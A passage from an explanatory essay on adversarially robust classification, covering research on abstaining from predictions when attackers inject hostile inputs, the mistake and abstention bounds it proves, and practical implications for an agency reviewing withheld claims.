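Finding the best-fitting rule can also be very slow. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes a series of faster algorithms that require assumptions about the training data but none about the hostile inputs, and *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) presents another. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) connects rejecting single inputs with the seemingly simpler task of rejecting a whole suspicious batch.

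### Deciding one case at a time

Many systems must respond to each input as it arrives and can't wait for a batch. In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) consider a stream of ordinary inputs into which an attacker can insert any number of others. The system doesn't know which inputs were inserted, but it learns the correct label after each one. It is penalized for every wrong answer, but for abstaining only when the input was ordinary.

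In the wage example, an attacker can keep choosing wages inside the remaining gap, so a system that has to answer may make mistakes indefinitely. A system that abstains inside the gap makes no mistakes, and over a million inputs it should abstain on no more than about 28 ordinary ones on average.

For more complicated rules, Goel and colleagues prove limits of d² × log T mistakes and 6d false abstentions over T inputs, if the system has access to the distribution of ordinary inputs. Without it, they prove limits of roughly √T, and only for a few simple types of rule.

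Research in 2026 answered most of the remaining questions. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, proved that a total of about √T errors can be unavoidable without that knowledge, even when d is 1. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first guarantee that covers every type of rule with a finite d, for attackers who fix their inputs in advance. In November, Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, found the best possible trade-off against such attackers. For a million inputs and d = 1, their results imply roughly the following:

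| Does the system know how ordinary inputs are distributed? | Mistakes | Ordinary inputs withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | At most 48 | At most 2 on average |
| No, balanced setting | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| No, cautious setting | About 100 | About 10,000 |

(The last two rows omit constant factors.) The difference is a good reason to keep a sample of ordinary cases that no outsider could have tampered with, although a sample is weaker than the exact knowledge the theory assumes.

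All these results assume there is no penalty for abstaining on a hostile input. That suits the example Blanchard and colleagues give, a processor that guesses which way a program will branch, because if it abstains it waits for the answer, as it would have done without guessing. But in an agency where people review the withheld files, abstaining to avoid confident mistakes makes it easier for an attacker to overload the reviewers. A million hostile files, all withheld, would count as no errors but would take 100,000 hours to review at six minutes each.

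Yu and Blanchard mention that an abstention could trigger a cautious default instead of a human review. That saves labour, but if the default is to withhold payment, honest claimants with unusual files go unpaid. These models also require an agency to learn the correct label for the cases it answers, which rarely happens.

### What an ordinary threshold protects against

A confidence threshold set on past cases can limit errors on similar new ones. It also stops hostile inputs that happen to leave the classifier unsure, as most of the successful attacks on Jev did. But it doesn't limit errors on inputs that someone has chosen because the classifier is confidently wrong about them.

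Repeated attacks are often easier to spot than a single hostile input, so an operator should look for clusters of near-identical cases and limit how many one sender can submit. Putting suspicious cases in a separate queue would keep honest claimants from waiting behind them, as long as someone still reviews that queue. These measures don't restrain a dishonest operator, who controls both the classifier and the threshold. Doing so requires an outside auditor who has data on what happened to the people whose cases the operator withheld.
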